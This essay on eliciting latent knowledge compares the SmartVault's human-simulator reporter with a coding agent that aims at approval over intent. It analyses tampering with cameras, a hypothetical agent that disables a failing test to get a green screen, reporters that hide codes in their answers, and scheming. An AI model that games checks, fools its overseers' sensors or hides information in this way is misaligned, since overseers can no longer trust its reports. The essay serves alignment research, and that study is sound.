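# How the choice between human intent and human approval differs from the human-simulator problem in eliciting latent knowledge

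## The two choices being compared

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want. The challenge is to train a system to report what it has learned about a situation when it has learned more than its human overseers can see. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the problem in December 2021 and said in its announcement that the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

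A second alignment problem resembles ELK. Developers train AI systems on people's ratings, and people can rate only what they see. A system trained this way may end up doing what the person wanted or whatever earns a high rating, and most of the time the two coincide. Whether this is the same problem as ELK depends on what each system has to learn.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators that no person could operate them well, so an AI does. The main part of that AI is a *predictor*, a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People watch the forecast videos and judge whether they look good. Another model learns to predict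 those judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecasts should score well.

The search includes plans that nobody can understand. Some plans that end with a diamond on the screen swap the real one for a fake or tamper with the camera. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because sophisticated enough plans may get around any set of sensors, and because they think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

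If the predictor correctly forecasts that a tampered camera will go on showing a diamond, it must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. To get that information out, Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People label its training data, so training has to stick to cases they can judge. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI run the vault, since its attempts at tampering would be obvious. They hope the reporter will then also answer correctly in cases people can't judge.

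Two very different reporters do equally well in this training. To describe them, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, so that the observed values can be used to infer the rest. The two nets have different variables. The predictor's might have one for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. The human's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

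The *direct translator* converts the predictor's net into the human's. It goes through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human's variable to match, so it answers with what the human should believe. The *human simulator* ignores nearly all of the predictor's net. It uses the footage, the actions and the forecast video to work out what a person would conclude after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

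The labellers are right on the training cases, so "should" and "would" coincide and the two reporters give the same answers. They also have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Now suppose the search finds an attack that corrupts memory under innocuous-looking conditions by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The diamond is gone, but the video shows it in place. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. A search that relies on the human simulator's answers will keep choosing plans that tamper.

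When two reporters fit the labels equally well, the labels cannot determine which one training will produce. The outcome then depends on what else training favours, and simplicity is the usual candidate. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator copies them and so has the lower loss, but Christiano and colleagues mostly set errors aside to study the case where the reporters tie. Because they look for methods that hold up in the worst case, the possibility of a human simulator is enough for them to reject the simple training method.

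### Maria's date bug

Maria maintains an invoicing program. Invoices issued on 29 February carry the wrong due date, so an automated test fails. She asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs code on its own, to fix the bug. When the agent finishes, she sees only the test screen, which is red or green. The agent can turn the screen green by repairing the date calculation or by disabling the test.

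A person's *intent* is what they wanted from a request when they made it. Their *approval* is the rating they give an outcome after seeing what they are shown of it. When Maria asks for a bug to be fixed, her intent is a fact about her mind at that moment, her approval is a fact about her later behaviour, and whether the bug is fixed is a fact about the code. These facts are easy to confuse because they agree in ordinary cases.

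| What happens | Is the bug fixed? | What did Maria want? | How does she rate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repairs the code; the screen is green | Yes | Correct due dates | High |
| The agent disables the test; the screen is green | No | Correct due dates | High |
| The agent repairs the code; an unrelated fault turns the screen red | Yes | Correct due dates | Low |

Her intent is the same in every row because it was settled before the agent acted, but her rating depends on the colour of the screen. An agent that aims at approval has no reason to prefer the first row to the second, and it has a reason to prefer the second if disabling the test takes less work.

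The word "intent" in alignment comes largely from Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the SmartVault case. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined an intent-aligned system as one that is trying to do what its user wants it to do. His earlier *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives almost the same definition and allows for honest mistakes. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its operator wants apples counts as aligned even if the operator wanted something else. An agent that misread Maria's request and carefully repaired a different date bug would also count as aligned, but one that disabled the test to get a green screen would not.

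Christiano also granted that "what H wants", where H is the human operator, is an even more problematic phrase than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. He had in mind some idealised version of a person's wants. Maria's case requires only the narrower notion of what she wanted when she made one request.

### Why they look alike

Suppose the developers of Maria's agent train it on thousands of requests like hers and, like ARC, use only cases where the person giving the rating can tell what the agent did. The agent might learn to produce outcomes that give the person what they wanted, or outcomes that the person will rate highly. In these cases people rate an outcome highly exactly when it gives them what they wanted, so both aims fit every rating.

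In both comparisons, one of the two candidates copies the process that produced the labels. *ELK Proposal*, a later attempt at a solution, notes that in the vault example the human simulator gets every training question right because it reproduces the labelling process exactly. Likewise, no model can fit a set of ratings better than one that predicts how the raters rate. In each comparison, the candidates diverge once the system can do something that the person does not notice, such as disabling a test.

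Labelling errors also have the same effect in both cases. If even a few raters in training approve a passing test report when a test has been disabled, approval fits the data better than intent does. Christiano and colleagues trace this worry to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, in which the most accurate model of the labels always includes the person who presses the labelling button. The title is already about intent, because the person pointing means the object, while the data contain only the gesture.

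### Who has drawn the comparison

The closest thing to an explicit statement is *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, which begins with an ELK predictor whose environment includes a person sorting objects into trees and non-trees. To predict this person, the predictor needs a model of the procedure the person actually uses, which a good enough fake tree can fool. The author separately tries to define what is "actually" a tree as the verdict the person would reach after unlimited study, but concedes that such a limit may not exist and would be less useful for predicting the person anyway.

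The author then applies the argument to human values. A language model trained on human text will contain a model of how people judge things, but those judgments are the wrong thing for an AI to maximise because people can be fooled, as with the tree. A commenter objected that a model trained with live human feedback on, say, cutting down a tree would have to learn how human words relate to real things. The author answered that a papier-mâché tree could still fool the person giving the feedback.

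The reply is sound within its scope, and it applies directly to Maria and her green screen. But values are broader than intent. The question of what counts as good after unlimited reflection may have no definite answer, whereas Maria wanted correct due dates and could have said so.

*Alignment By Default*, an earlier essay, describes the same structure without the ELK vocabulary. It supposes that developers first train a model purely to predict, and that this model contains a simple internal representation of human values. They then train a second system, with access to the first, on data about what people want. This data fits human values, but it also fits the process that collected it, which is the proxy the developers want to avoid. They hope the second system uses the existing representation of values and never works out how the data was collected. For this to happen, the data must be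 good enough to suggest values but too noisy to reveal the process, and the author allows that no data may meet both conditions. The author guesses that a simple representation of values has about a 70% chance of existing, that the rest then has a 10 to 20% chance of working, and that the whole path has around a 10% chance. The essay explicitly treats the target as a property of human beings, which is the main way intent differs from the diamond.

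The forum answer *how is arc planning to use elk* connects the two problems in another way. On this account, ARC hopes to train systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. If the overseers know everything the system knows, this is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on people's ratings. If they know less, ELK would make their approval better informed by giving them the missing facts before they rate. A working reporter would tell Maria about the disabled test, and her rating would drop. Her informed approval would then be close to her intent, though she might still have changed her mind between asking and rating.

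*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* warns against the comparison, at least in its usual form. It says that people new to ELK think the danger is a reporter with the goal of looking good to humans, which it considers a serious but separate problem for AI safety. The human simulator fails because of its structure. It reasons for itself, much as a human would, instead of reading answers off the predictor, so it lacks the ability to answer questions that are too hard for humans. An agent that disables Maria's test does not lack ability in this sense, because it has the relevant fact, having disabled the test itself. It acts for the sake of the rating anyway.

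This correction is fair, but usage is looser than it suggests. Christiano and colleagues at one point describe the human simulator as a short-sighted way of "playing the training game", which gives the answers a human will find most convincing. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, the bad alternative to honest answering is a policy of gaming the loss function, and predicting human answers is one version of it. The comparison works better if it leaves motives out. For example, a component that scores the agent's plans by reading the agent's internal state could compute either whether a plan gives Maria what she wanted or how she will rate it from what she sees, which is a choice between two computations, as it is with the reporters.

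None of these writers asks whether the arguments about which reporter is simpler still work when the target is a person's intent, and no full treatment of that question seems to exist. The comparison has to draw on separate literatures: the work on ELK, the theory of inferring preferences from behaviour, the philosophy of mind, and experiments on language models.

### A target inside a human mind

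ARC chose the diamond partly to avoid questions about minds. Christiano and colleagues point out that facts about the vault are straightforward and concern objective properties of the outside world. They leave the complexity and incoherence of human values out of scope, and put the question of how good an action's consequences are far outside the "narrow" version of ELK they study. As a result, the direct translator's answer depends on where the diamond is, while the human simulator's depends on what a person would think.

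That contrast seems to disappear in Maria's case, because what she wanted and how she will rate the result are both facts about her. For either, the agent appears to need a *human model*, the part of an AI's knowledge that represents a person's beliefs, wants and behaviour.

ELK does cover some facts about minds, however. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* includes "What is Bob thinking right now?" among its sample questions. Christiano and colleagues also describe a man who answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. They hold that if a tiny machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain and produces the answer, it would be unambiguously wrong to explain the answer by what he learned in school. So they accept that at least some questions about why a person said something have definite answers.

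A reporter could therefore be asked "What did Maria want?" A direct translator would read the answer off the AI's model of Maria, while a human simulator would predict what a labeller would say she wanted. In that form, the question about intent is a case of ELK rather than a parallel to it. But an agent that does what Maria wanted also has to get the code right, and whether the code is right looks much more like ELK's question about the diamond.

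This matters because the most natural simplicity argument favours the direct translator on the ground that only the human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person. If intent and approval both require a model of Maria, that argument does not apply to them, and it is not obvious which of the two, if either, is simpler.

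## The simplicity arguments about truthful reporting

A *simplicity argument* holds that when two models are equally accurate, training will favour the one with the smaller *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify the model. Developers can strengthen that tendency with a *regularizer*, an extra term in the loss that penalises some property of the model other than its errors.

People often confuse two simplicity arguments about the vault. One assumes that the reporter must contain its own model of a human. The other assumes that the predictor already models people, because they are part of the world it forecasts, so the reporter can use that model. Both compare the direct translator with the human simulator on questions about the outside world, such as where the diamond is. But they count the complexity of the human model differently, and they initially favour opposite reporters.

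### Why better labels do not settle it

Christiano and colleagues rely on simplicity only after trying to fix the training data. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes the labels. The operator knows which of a hundred possible software flaws the plan exploited, but an observer might check a few others and conclude that nothing happened. A reporter that imitates the observer would get such cases wrong. A reporter that searches the human Bayes net more thoroughly than any observer, checking all hundred flaws, would get these cases right, but it would still miss an attack that depends on physics outside that net.

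AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its loss, may acquire some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than any process people can follow, even an automated one. People could instead adopt the best-predicting network as it is. In the worst case, that network has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so they could use it to label only the video itself. This is an *ontology mismatch*, a difference between the concepts an AI uses to represent something and the concepts humans use. Since none of these datasets excludes every bad reporter, Christiano and his co-authors look for a structural difference to penalise.

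### If the reporter needs its own human model

A complete description of the human simulator has to include the human's whole Bayes net, a procedure for inference in it, and a way to read the video out of the predictor. The direct translator looks shorter to describe. It needs one function for each human concept, such as the loop over points in space that finds the diamond, but it can leave out how the concepts relate to one another because the predictor has already inferred what is happening. The gap widens if the reporter only has to answer one narrow kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds, because the translator then needs only a handful of functions while the simulator still needs the entire net.

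The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's length depends on the human's net and doesn't change as the predictor grows, but the translator's length can grow. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that counts the people in a room. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, this reporter is fairly short. It gets longer as the predictor moves to molecules, then atoms, then fields, and at some point it may exceed the length of the whole human simulator. They concede that the example is not very realistic and that the physical world has finite complexity, but they see no obvious upper bound on the complexity of translation and think it may already be high for existing deep networks.

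One example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by fixed rules about their neighbours. The predictor represents every cell. The humans see only the count of live cells in each large block, and they explain the changing counts with a short list of objects, one of which has size 5 and moves diagonally. A reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge into these terms must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. A reporter that simulates the humans needs only the rules for how the objects behave. The length of those rules grows more slowly, so the simulator is shorter than the translator if the objects are big enough.

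This proves that the human simulator can have a shorter description than the translator, which is enough for a worst-case analysis, but it gives no reason to expect that in any particular network. The translator has the shorter description when the predictor's concepts are close to human ones, and may lose that advantage as the concepts become less similar.

### If the predictor already contains people

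Christiano had made a different argument in 2021, before the ELK report. He imagined a model that watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People watch the later footage and write the correct answers for training. To forecast well, the model has to represent Alice and everyone around her, and a good enough model will also represent the people who write the answers.

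A human simulator then needs no extra bits for its model of humans. It adds only a *pointer cost*, the extra bits needed to pick out one quantity inside a model that already exists. Here the quantity is whatever ends up in the training set. A direct translator has to connect the model's internal states to English sentences, and the obvious way to do that is to specify the meaning of the language from scratch. This information is redundant, because the people in the world model already speak English, but the translator has no simple way to use that fact.

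Christiano gave illustrative numbers for this. Suppose the world model takes about a trillion bits. A head is a small component that turns the world model's contents into answers. The simulating head takes 1,000 bits and the translating head takes 10,000, so the simulator is 9,000 bits shorter overall. A simplicity prior halves a model's probability for every extra bit, so it would favour the simulator by a factor of 2 to the power of 9,000, even though 9,000 bits is a tiny fraction of a trillion.

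His remedy was to put both heads in the model and specify it in two stages. The first stage fixes both heads and about half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. The second fills in the rest, including the people, on the condition that the two heads agree on the training set. This condition saves bits because it leaves fewer candidates to choose from. If only one candidate in eight satisfies it, picking out the right one takes three fewer bits. If only one in 2^10,000 of the possible human models would use English the way the translating head does, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits.

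| Model | World model | Heads | Saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator alone | N | 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 |
| Direct translator alone | N | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Both heads, no condition | N | 11,000 | 0 | N + 11,000 |
| Both heads, forced to agree | N | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |

The translating head's description of English helps to specify the people, so the model does not have to describe English twice. This calculation holds only if a random human model and a random translating head are equally unlikely to get English right. Even then, the scheme can at best produce a tie. A model can always satisfy the condition by making one head a copy of the other, so agreement cannot save more description length than the translating head adds.

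To break the tie, Christiano suggested adding a second, more careful labelling process that uses extra records and AI help to catch some mistakes in the ordinary labels. A simulator of the ordinary labellers would then fail on the corrected cases. A simulator of the careful process would fit them, but he supposed it would need 2,000 bits, 1,000 more than the two-headed model. He admitted that the assumptions behind this were somewhat heroic.

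*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of work with Christiano on the scheme, first considers whether the simulator has an advantage to overcome. A world model that includes people must already contain a great deal of information about language. If the translating head can reuse that information, the simulator may have no advantage even without the two stages, and the paper considers this very plausible. This could fail in two ways. The model might represent people neuron by neuron, with nothing about English in a form that a head could easily read. Or it might represent their reasoning at a higher level, including their mistakes, in which case a head that copies the machinery also copies the mistakes and behaves like the simulator.

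The same post describes several problems with the scheme. The calculation leaves out the complexity of deciding which parameters belong to which stage. A bad model can also use the free condition for something other than making the heads agree. It can leave the whole world model to the later stage and require that this model predict one part of each training input from another part. That condition may determine most of the world model, including language, so also requiring the heads to agree would reduce the complexity by almost nothing more.

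One patch is to check the heads on all possible inputs instead of the training set, and to exempt questions that the person could not understand. But then if the human model understands nothing, every question is exempt. The author calls this basically fatal to the patched version.

### How the two arguments fit together

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues say that if developers train the predictor and the reporter together, it seems almost inevitable that the reporter will reuse the predictor's knowledge of people. Their main argument nevertheless assumes a reporter that builds its own human model. A method that blocks reuse would not prevent this, and the reporter's own model could still be shorter than translation. This argument also covers predictors in domains that contain no people.

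That choice is sensible for someone who wants a method that never fails, but it hides a difference that matters when the question is about a person. If a model of the human has to be added, simplicity favors the translator at first, and the translator loses that advantage only if translation becomes long. Simplicity favors the simulator at first if the human model is already present.

Christiano also wrote down a formal version, in which a simulator can be simpler even if the AI has no other use for a predictive model of humans. Let S be the set of histories that a person can conceive of, each one saying, for example, which solid objects exist and how they move. P is the person's probability distribution over those histories. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O is the function that says which video each history would produce. The AI has its own histories S′, its own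 distribution P′ and its own function O′, but the same Ω. A function called Answer turns a distribution over S into a reply to a question q. After seeing a video ω, an idealised person replies with

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

In words, the person keeps the histories that would have produced the video, weighs them by how likely they seemed beforehand, and answers from the result. The direct translator computes something else:

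IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

Here the AI does the inference with its own histories, and the *correspondence* c maps each of them to a human one, for instance by grouping particles into objects. Suppose a cat is in the room in one of the AI's histories, and in another a hacker has made the camera show a cat. The correspondence c maps these to two distinct human histories. HumanAnswer amounts to a different mapping, from the AI's history to the video and then to whatever the person would infer from it. If the hack is good enough, that mapping sends both histories to "there is a cat in the room".

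Both functions need the AI's world model and Answer. HumanAnswer also needs P and O, and IntendedAnswer also needs c. Christiano thought c may be longer than P and O because people plausibly form their view of the world by looking for simple models that fit ordinary experience. If so, P and O have short descriptions almost by construction. There is no similar reason for c to be short, since it has to connect two models that developed separately. He called the argument shaky and acknowledged that c might be simple. The argument is probably the weakest part of the case against the translator, because nobody has measured the length of such a mapping for a realistic AI.

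### Penalties on other properties

Penalising length does not reliably favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues consider four other penalties that might, and find a counterexample to each.

The simplest proposal is to penalize computing time. A simulator has to run inference over the human net to answer even one question, whereas a translator can look up the answer in work the predictor has already done. But looking things up gets slow when the predictor's net has, say, 10¹³ variables, while inference in the human net might take a fixed amount of work, so the penalty could favor the simulator. Exact inference in the human net cannot always be feasible, since the world contains problems like reading an encrypted message. To make use of this, the training questions would have to include problems that the translator can solve and the simulator can't, but neither could read an encrypted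 message. Christiano and his co-authors think this counterexample leaves more hope than the earlier ones, because a clever dataset might give the translator a lasting advantage in speed. Christiano later clarified that the reporter's computation can grow without limit, but perhaps not faster than the predictor's. It might stay at something like 0.1% of the predictor's.

Another penalty relies on the predictor computing the forecast video last. The simulator needs that video and the translator does not, so the penalty counts all the computation behind whatever a reporter reads, plus the reporter's own. Suppose a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has represented the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the camera will show the rip.

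The counterexample is a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera so that nobody will notice anything and goes ahead only if the theft can stay hidden. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter saves time by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, but in this case it gives a false answer.

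A penalty can also target reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might detect a diamond by testing whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, and it would produce gibberish with a predictor that used those variables for something else. A simulator works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. The rationale for the penalty is that a translator's parameters also carry information about its predictor, so the two together may take fewer bits than a predictor and a simulator.

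A bad reporter can escape this penalty by storing a description of the expected predictor, checking a few variables before each answer, and replying with nonsense if they look wrong. Storing the description makes the reporter much more complex if the predictor takes many bits to describe. But a very large predictor can have a short description, as when it applies the same few physical laws to every atom in a room. Christiano and colleagues note that such a predictor also needs information about how the atoms are likely to be arranged at the start, including the ones that make up people, and this is complex. They doubt that this complexity is enough to make the penalty work, but they do not consider the question closed.

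The last of the four compares a reporter's answers across many situations. In the example, an action that looks harmless, such as repeatedly reading one place in memory, is a step towards corrupting the camera. Given that action, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to successful tampering, while people assign 1%. Both assign a 1% chance to actually stopping the robber. The predictor therefore gives about a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe. When it does, a person would think tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator reports about a 25% chance of each and almost no chance of both. The translator reports 49% and 1%, with no correlation between them. An overseer who noticed the strange negative correlation in the simulator's answers could penalise it.

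A reporter could get around this by starting from the simulator's answers, searching for correlations of this kind, and adjusting the answers until the correlations disappear. The computation this search needs depends mostly on the size of the human net, so if the predictor is a trillion times larger, searching may still take less computation than translating. Christiano and his co-authors say that this reasoning is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check may exist that gives the translator a large advantage.

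These counterexamples all assume a human net of fixed size and a predictor that can grow without limit. They show that no penalty on the list is safe in every case, but not how often any of the penalties would fail in practice. If they had to act at short notice, Christiano and his co-authors would train many reporters with different penalties and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter reported tampering.

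### Mistakes in the labels

The argument so far assumes perfect labels. If some labels are wrong, the simulator gains an advantage in accuracy that grows with the amount of data, while any advantage in description length stays the same size. Suppose a regularizer gave the translator a 9,000-bit advantage over the simulator. Suppose also that the simulator predicts each wrong label exactly, while the translator gives it a probability of one in a thousand, a loss of about 10 bits. About 900 wrong labels would cancel the translator's advantage, and with a fixed error rate, a large enough dataset will always contain that many.

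Christiano and colleagues think this problem is easier than finding the right regularizer. They suggest penalizing a reporter only when its answer is unambiguously worse than some alternative, so that harmless quirks in how people phrase things do not count against truthful answers. An AI critic could point out how a labeller might be wrong, and developers could drop the cases that then look doubtful. Developers could also search for and relabel the few examples that influence the reporter unusually strongly. If training needs a billion labels without a single mistake, the error rate has to be around one in a billion, which Christiano and colleagues consider potentially achievable with enough care. These measures help only if training already favours the translator to some degree.

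### What the prize entries added

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new approaches to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Most entries explored ideas ARC had already considered, but several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it.

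A common idea was to reward informative answers, meaning answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. The simulator would not earn this reward in cases where it gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or a hacked camera makes it look safe. But a reporter can earn it without being truthful, by using the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Many entrants therefore required the answers to be useful to a second AI, for example one that has to guess the predictor's internal state from them.

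This encourages hidden codes. A reporter can pack information into its choice of words or, if the rules forbid that, into its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Its answer about whether anyone has tampered with the camera can also become part of the code, because people cannot check that answer in the cases that matter.

Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. Imagine a series of robberies in which a fake screen goes up in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The translator's answers barely change from one robbery to the next. The simulator reports a theft each time until the camera misses the screen going up, then abruptly switches to reporting no theft.

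A small change is hard to define. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes what the state means, so the translator would look more erratic than the simulator.

Several entrants suggested training a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with a reporter that differs only slightly from the one before. They hope that the first reporter will translate, because translation is easy for a simple predictor, and that adjusting the translation at each later step will be simpler than switching to simulating a person. The Alignment Research Center answers that a predictor may at some point develop a second way of representing the world, without any intermediate stages. In the Game of Life, it might start to represent moving objects as well as cells. The translator would then need an entire new set of functions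 at once, and adding a human simulator for that part could be simpler.

Other entries relied on AI assistants to help people write better labels. In ARC's view, these entries do not change the argument, because the human simulator it has in mind already imitates people who have all the AI help that training can provide.

### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 ARC hoped to make significant progress within a year. Christiano gave a 50% chance that the worst-case problem has a solution, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture.

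ARC was most interested at the time in asking why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. People expect a diamond that is in the room now to be there a minute later. A translator's answers meet that expectation because the predictor's internal structure makes it true, whereas a simulator's answers meet it because the simulator searches for stories that a person would find consistent. A training method that could distinguish these reasons might reward the right one. Christiano and colleagues said that they could not yet define what a reason is.

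Much of the later work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is an attempt to say it. ARC now describes its research as finding formal mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave, and in 2025 it narrowed the goal further. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the aim of understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running the network on many random inputs and looking at the results. This aim is based on the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, presents the principle as the conjecture that whatever one can estimate by sampling, one can estimate at least as well with an algorithm that uses the network's internal structure.

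The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports an algorithm that reads the weights of a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, and estimates its average output more efficiently than sampling does. The guarantee holds on average over possible settings of the weights. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks of this kind. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no latent knowledge to elicit. These results therefore do not yet bear on the choice between a translator and a simulator.

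Christiano has returned to ARC as executive director, and in *Returning to ARC* he says he wants to use such explanations to detect and address misalignment. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, suggests one reason for the change of direction. The visitor found that ELK made philosophical sense but struggled to turn it into experiments on current models.

One commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that explanations can be made to cover scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training while pursuing other aims, without also spending effort on everything else that has no effect on performance. Another commenter, who had recently rejoined ARC, replied that the answers to most such questions were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting.

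## What each candidate has to know about a person

The conclusion of any of these simplicity arguments depends on how much each reporter has to know about people. This is easy to settle for the diamond, since only the human simulator has to know how a person forms a belief from a video. Maria's request is harder because the human model has several parts, and an agent may need only one of them. The parts are what she wants, the concepts she thinks in, what she comes to believe from looking at a screen, and how she gives ratings.

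### Four kinds of question

Suppose Maria labels the training data for a reporter attached to her coding agent. She could ask the reporter about the program, a colleague's thoughts, her own thoughts, or whether the finished work is what she wanted.

| Kind of question | Example | What makes an answer true | What Maria can go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | Do invoices issued on 29 February carry the right due date? | The program and the payment terms | The test screen, and the code if she reads it |
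| Someone else's mind | What did the colleague who wrote the test want it to check? | The colleague's mind at the time | The colleague's words and the test itself |
| The labeller's own mind | What did Maria want when she made the request? | Maria's mind at the time | Her memory |
| Fulfilment | Did Maria get what she wanted? | Her mind at the time, and the program | Her memory and the test screen |

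The question about the program has the same form as the question about the diamond. Whether the answer is true doesn't depend on any fact about Maria, so a truthful reporter needs to understand only the concepts in the question.

The problem included questions about minds before it was called ELK. In 2020 Christiano called information *accessible* if people can check it directly, or if the simplest model that supplies checkable information also supplies it. For example, a model that forecasts tomorrow correctly might also forecast next month correctly, though he considered that kind of transfer risky. He called all other information *inaccessible*.

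His main example was a woman called Alice. Developers can check a model's predictions of what Alice will say next by waiting for her to speak. A good model of this kind probably represents her thoughts in some detail, since her thoughts explain her words. But the model would need extra machinery to turn that representation into an answer to "What is Alice thinking?", and nobody could check the answer.

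Most of Christiano's other examples were about hidden facts other than thoughts. People can check what a bank statement shows but not how much money they really have, and what a computer screen shows but not whether someone has compromised the computer. He treated a thought as another hidden cause of what people observe, and getting a model to report a thought as the same problem as getting it to report any other hidden cause.

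When someone asks "Is Alice actually happy?", the direct translator puts its representation of her psychology into words. The rival reporter instead answers the question "What answer would sound most believable to the person asking?" The first needs a model of Alice, and the second needs a model of the person asking. In ARC's example, the direct translator could do without a human model only because the question was about a diamond.

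If Alice does the labelling herself, she is both judge and subject, so both candidates draw on a model of the same mind. The honest model describes how she is, and the other predicts how she would describe herself. Their answers probably differ less often than answers about a diamond do, because Alice doesn't need a camera to find out what she wants. They still differ when she has forgotten, is embarrassed by the truth, or has never thought about it. Maria's wish for correct due dates is an easy case, but if she had asked the agent to make the invoices "look more professional", she might have discovered what she wanted only when she saw a version that lacked it.

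This advantage goes away when someone other than the user does the labelling. If developers pay raters to judge responses to requests that other people wrote, the raters have to work out from the wording what someone else wanted.

Christiano and colleagues list signs that together strongly suggest a model knows a better answer than the one it gives. The question is about something in the real world, that thing has effects people can observe and roughly understand, and the model does better in training because some feature of its computation tracks the thing. What Maria wanted seems to meet these conditions. It affects what she types, whether she complains, and whether she reopens the request, and an AI that forecasts any of this well has to keep track of what she wanted. Some facts of this kind may not be definite enough to report, but her wish for correct due dates is about as definite as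 a want can be.

### Whether she got what she wanted

Intent therefore splits into two questions. The *content question* is what the person wanted, and the *satisfaction question* is whether an outcome gives the person what they wanted. A little notation keeps them apart:

- d is what Maria wants, written as a condition: every invoice carries the due date that the payment terms require.
- ω is what she sees, here the test screen.
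- b(ω) is what she believes after seeing it.
- s′ is the situation as the AI represents it.
- c(s′) is the correct translation of s′ into her concepts, with c the same correspondence as in Christiano's formal version of the vault.

Her intent is satisfied when d matches c(s′), that is, when the situation meets the condition. She approves when d matches b(ω), unless habits such as generosity, haste or a liking for polite summaries affect her rating.

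| What the agent does | c(s′): the dates are | b(ω): she thinks the dates are | Does d match c(s′)? | Does d match b(ω)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the code; the screen is green | Right | Right | Yes | Yes |
| Disables the test; the screen is green | Wrong | Right | No | Yes |
| Repairs the code; an unrelated fault turns the screen red | Right | Wrong | Yes | No |
| Changes nothing; the screen is red | Wrong | Wrong | No | No |

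The same d appears in both comparisons, but under intent the agent compares it with the situation s′, and under approval with Maria's belief about s′. Her belief also depends on s′, but indirectly, because the situation determines what the screen shows and she forms her belief from the screen. In the vault, the human simulator's answers depend on the situation in the same indirect way.

Answering satisfaction questions truthfully is at least as hard as solving ELK. For any yes-or-no question about the world that a person can understand, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera, we can imagine a person who wants the answer to be no. Asking whether she has what she wants is then the same as asking whether the camera is intact. A reporter that answered every satisfaction question truthfully would therefore answer all these yes-or-no questions truthfully too, including the ones people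 can't check.

The content question doesn't contain it. The agent can settle d before it touches the code, and no mistake about the code would change the answer. The content question is still an instance of ELK, but it is a single question about one mind, and an agent could answer it correctly without knowing whether the test screen shows the true results.

An agent can therefore disable Maria's test because of either of two mistakes. One agent thinks she wanted the tests to show as passing, perhaps because she wrote "get the tests passing". It has the wrong d and compares it correctly with the true state of the program. Another agent knows she wanted correct dates but scores its plans by what she will believe. Maria can correct the first agent by adding "I mean the dates", but this would not change the second, which already has d right.

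Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the difference between satisfaction and approval a precise form. They study raters who see only part of what happened. G(s) is the true value of a sequence of states s, O(s) is what the rater observes, and B gives the probability that the rater then assigns to each sequence that might have produced it. The rater prefers whichever outcome has the higher expected value under B, with some random error. Lang and colleagues show that when a given sequence of states always produces the same observations, standard training on such preferences ends up maximising

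G_obs(s) = the average of G over the sequences the rater considers possible after seeing O(s), weighted by B.

This measures how good the outcome looks, whereas G(s) measures how good it is. G plays the same role here as d, except that it gives each outcome a number instead of a yes or no.

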